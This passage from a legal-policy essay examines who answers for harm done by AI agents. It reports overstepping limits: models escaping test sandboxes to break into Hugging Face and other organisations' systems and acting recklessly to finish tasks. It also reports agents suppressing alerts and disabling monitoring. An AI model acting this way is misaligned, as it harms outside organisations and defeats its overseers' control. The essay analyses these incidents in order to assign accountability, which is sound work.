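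An employer's liability ends when the employee goes on what judges have called a "frolic" since the 1830s. A delivery driver who stops for cigarettes between two customers is on a detour, a minor departure from the job, and the employer usually still pays for an accident. If the driver instead takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, that is a frolic, and the employer is not liable for an accident.

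Like the bus driver, the fitness agent was doing the job it was given, but in a way its user had not authorised. Treating the user as its employer would therefore make him pay, which seems harsh. Employers answer for their staff partly because they choose, train and supervise them, profit from their work and can insure against their mistakes. The developer did more of this than the user, who was closer to a taxi passenger asking the driver to hurry. A port that ran 200 agents all day, set their permissions and read their logs would be much more like an employer.

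The legal idea of a frolic, which excuses an employer when an employee causes harm while pursuing private business, fits AI agents poorly. The victim can sue an employee who was on a frolic, but an AI agent has no private business and no money. If a court excused the user because the agent was on a frolic, the victim would get nothing unless the developer had to pay.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

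Yao proposes dividing liability between users and developers according to how the person and the AI system were working together. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, and ordinary product liability law applies. In joint planning, the person may set the goal while the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent may recommend something that the person then carries out, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one that nobody presented to the user.

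Yao classifies each harmful step separately, because an agent may begin by following a plan and later drift away from it. A court would ask four questions that the log should answer:

| Question | Answer for Davos |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes: a speaking slot or meetings |
| Do logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act? | Probably, since sponsoring an event is a way into it |
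| Did the user's permissions cover the act? | This depends on the settings he chose |
| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes: it committed a large sum overnight |

Based on these answers, the Davos case counts as joint planning, even though Heyneman never approved the sponsorship. Yao borrows the rule for independent contractors, under which a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer, or the company that deployed the agent, may be liable if it let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts. In a case of drift, Yao would release the user from all liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

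The result for Davos is sensible, but the comparison with contractors only partly supports it. A client can usually leave a contractor responsible for its own methods because the contractor is a person or company that victims can sue. The contractor rule also determines who pays for accidents and other wrongs, so the businessman's claim to his 24,000 francs would still depend on authority. The rule for drift has a gap too. American strict product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so a user whose only loss is a large bill would usually need some other claim.

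Yao's practical advice, which doesn't depend on these comparisons, is that an agent should describe any step that is irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders, and wait for approval before taking it. Yao accepts that users may get used to these requests, as the experiments on approval habits suggest. A user who knowingly switches to an automatic mode bears more of the fault, but in Yao's view a setting that lets an agent send replies does not excuse a developer whose agent invents accusations against a stranger.

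### What the small print does

Even with a good claim against the developer, a user may recover very little. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users in the United States capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. For someone who paid $20 a month, the cap would be $240. If an agent under those terms ran up a $31,000 bill, that user would bear more than 99% of the loss, even if a court blamed the developer entirely.

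The same terms required business users to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sued over their use of the service. Suppose a travel company's agent damages a hotel's booking system, and the hotel wins $500,000 from the developer. Under such a term, the developer could try to recover the $500,000 from the travel company. If the hotel sued the travel company first, the cap would prevent the travel company from recovering much from the developer. The loss falls on the customer either way, so the developer has little financial reason to build a better safeguard, even though it could. A large customer may negotiate a higher cap, but an individual can only accept the terms or go without the service.

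These terms do not bind the hotel, which never agreed to them and can sue either company. Some laws also limit such terms. British companies cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and developers cannot contract out of the EU's new product liability rules. Neither rule would cover a purely financial loss like Heyneman's. A British consumer in his position would have to persuade a court that the cap was unfair.

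### Models that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. No customer had given these agents their instructions. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

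Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. The company had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models got out and took the test's answers from Hugging Face.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, although their instructions said they did not. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident,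 which it found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports similar disclosures from Meta and Google. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that incident had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took actions that nobody had authorised.

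OpenAI and Anthropic both assumed that a model under test could not reach the outside world. OpenAI's models got past a barrier it had built, while Anthropic's tests had no barrier in place. At the port, the first case would be like a vehicle breaking through the fence, and the second like a vehicle driving out through a gate nobody knew was open.

Carelessness is easier to argue in the second case, since Anthropic itself wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. OpenAI can reply that nobody knew about the weakness in its barrier. But OpenAI was testing how well models with their safeguards off could break into computer systems, so it could hardly call an attempt on the barrier unforeseeable.

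In July 2026, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it concluded instead that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to finish the task. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

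Anthropic also found that the models never pursued any goal outside the exercise. They were therefore not on a frolic, and if courts treated models as employees, the developers would have to pay, as the bus company did. There was no user to share the blame, though a testing partner might. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is commendable but does not settle who compensates the organisations its models entered.

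### Why hacking law fits badly

Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer knowing they have no permission. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told a model to enter another company's systems, and the staff did not know it was happening.

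The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, they would read like an indictment. He is right. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, partly for the company's benefit, because the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. But no employee had that intent in this incident, so a court would have to attribute the model's intent to the company. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official whom Tucker interviewed, thinks that would be hard. An appeals court ruling seems to support his view. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes it as saying that an AI agent can't violate hacking law "but you might".

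Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that a company can use ignorance as an excuse only once. After several incidents, a company that runs the same kind of test knows what may happen. But knowing that a model might break into something is different from knowing that it is doing so. Criminal lawyers usually call going ahead despite a known risk recklessness, and the 1986 Act mentions recklessness only in relation to damage that follows an intentional break-in.

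Congress could change this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators" (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). The bill was still a proposal in mid-October. Lawmakers would have to decide what prosecutors must prove about the operator's state of mind. The change would make little difference to cases like these if prosecutors still had to prove that the operator intended the break-in. But with no such requirement at all, a company could be guilty of a crime because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have found. Making it a crime to run a dangerous agent while consciously ignoring a serious risk would avoid both problems, and a company that had read the 2026 disclosures would struggle to claim it was unaware of the risk.

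### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Mills reported that no criminal charges had followed by 13 October, although by then OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian government health website. Tucker quotes FBI director Kash Patel as saying the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes. That approach would leave out every developer that disclosed an incident.

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if judges consider the technology useful, so Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies have worked together since.

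On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming the AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". AB 316 removes that defence, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and probably also that it has a right to sue over a break-in at another company.

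State governments have more power to demand answers. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's attorney general, one of the fifteen, has also subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Delaware approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure in 2025. A year later, the state's Department of Justice also subpoenaed the company, Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

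California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

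Bonta's approach avoids much of the difficulty over intent. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards, and it is easier to prove that a company knew about a danger than that it knew about a particular break-in. The claim about misleading statements depends on what people at OpenAI said and knew, so the models' intentions don't matter. If he wins, the remedy may change how the company runs its tests, which a fine alone might not do.

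No court had ruled on these claims by early December. That month, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for developers. Officials in Europe had begun discussing the incidents with both laboratories by August, according to The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

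Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, would sort AI systems by asking how dangerous they are and whether some person or organisation can answer for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that they took the idea from medieval English animal law:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
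| High risk | Pit bull: a driverless car, or a program that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

The owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and pays for any harm. A pit bull's owner has the same duties, but the dog also needs closer regulation. People tolerated foxes, but they killed wolves because wolves were dangerous and nobody could control them.

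A model can move between these groups when its user changes its permissions. Heyneman's agent would have been a Pomeranian if it could only draft emails for him to send. Once it could negotiate and accept terms by itself, it was more dangerous to his finances, but still far from the pit bull category. Regulators would therefore have to classify each use of a model together with its permissions, as engineers do when they define an operating domain.

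Kajunju's argument also fits animal law better than criminal law. Under the traditional English and American rule, an owner who knew that a dog was dangerous must pay for its bite, however careful the owner was. People call this the "one-bite rule" because an owner who has had no warning may escape liability the first time. The rule concerns compensation, so nobody has to prove that the owner wanted the dog to bite. If the rule applied to AI developers, the disclosures of summer 2026 would count as the first warning to the whole industry.

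Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. It seems closer to a pit bull that got over the wall, since OpenAI ran the models, shut down the unreleased one and now faces lawsuits. But a victim can hold an owner accountable only if somebody can trace the system to that owner. For five days Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent had attacked it, and if OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might never have found an owner to sue.

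### When agents hand work to other agents

Decisions become harder to trace when one agent divides a job among others. Weinstock describes a person who gives a task to an agent, which spreads it across thousands of specialised subagents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct the decisions afterwards. Agents can also fail to pass on their limits. Suppose the port's purchasing agent has a spending limit and hands work to 1,000 subagents, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of omitting the limit at each handover. If the handovers are independent, the chance that at least one subagent works without a limit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

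Better records would help. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging their activity. Yao wants tamper-evident logs of every instruction, action and approval. The developer or operator usually controls the log and may also be the defendant, so Yao would let courts treat a missing or selective log as evidence against whoever should have kept it. Otherwise a company could protect itself by recording as little as possible.

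A complete log can still be misleading. Yao's second question is whether the agent's declared steps connect the user's goal to the harm, but the agent writes those declarations. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic later regretted making strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said. When the company tested a new monitoring program on the same record, the program concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Courts should therefore give more weight to what an agent did, and to records it cannot write, such as a bank's or the victim's. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the log. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

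The law can also make somebody answer for what a chain of agents does, even if nobody can reconstruct the chain. In agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent generally answers to the principal for what the subagent does. If the same rule applied to companies that run AI agents, the port's supplier would answer to the port for every agent it started, directly or through other agents. The port would have to show that the harm came from the supplier's part of the chain, but not which of 1,000 subagents dropped the limit. The supplier could look for that subagent itself, and its liability would give it a good reason to.

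In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose digital credentials that identify an agent, the person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Others could then check the agent's powers before any harm occurs. If Heyneman's agent had carried a credential that let it arrange meetings but not spend money, the Swiss businessman could have checked it that night and seen that he had no deal.
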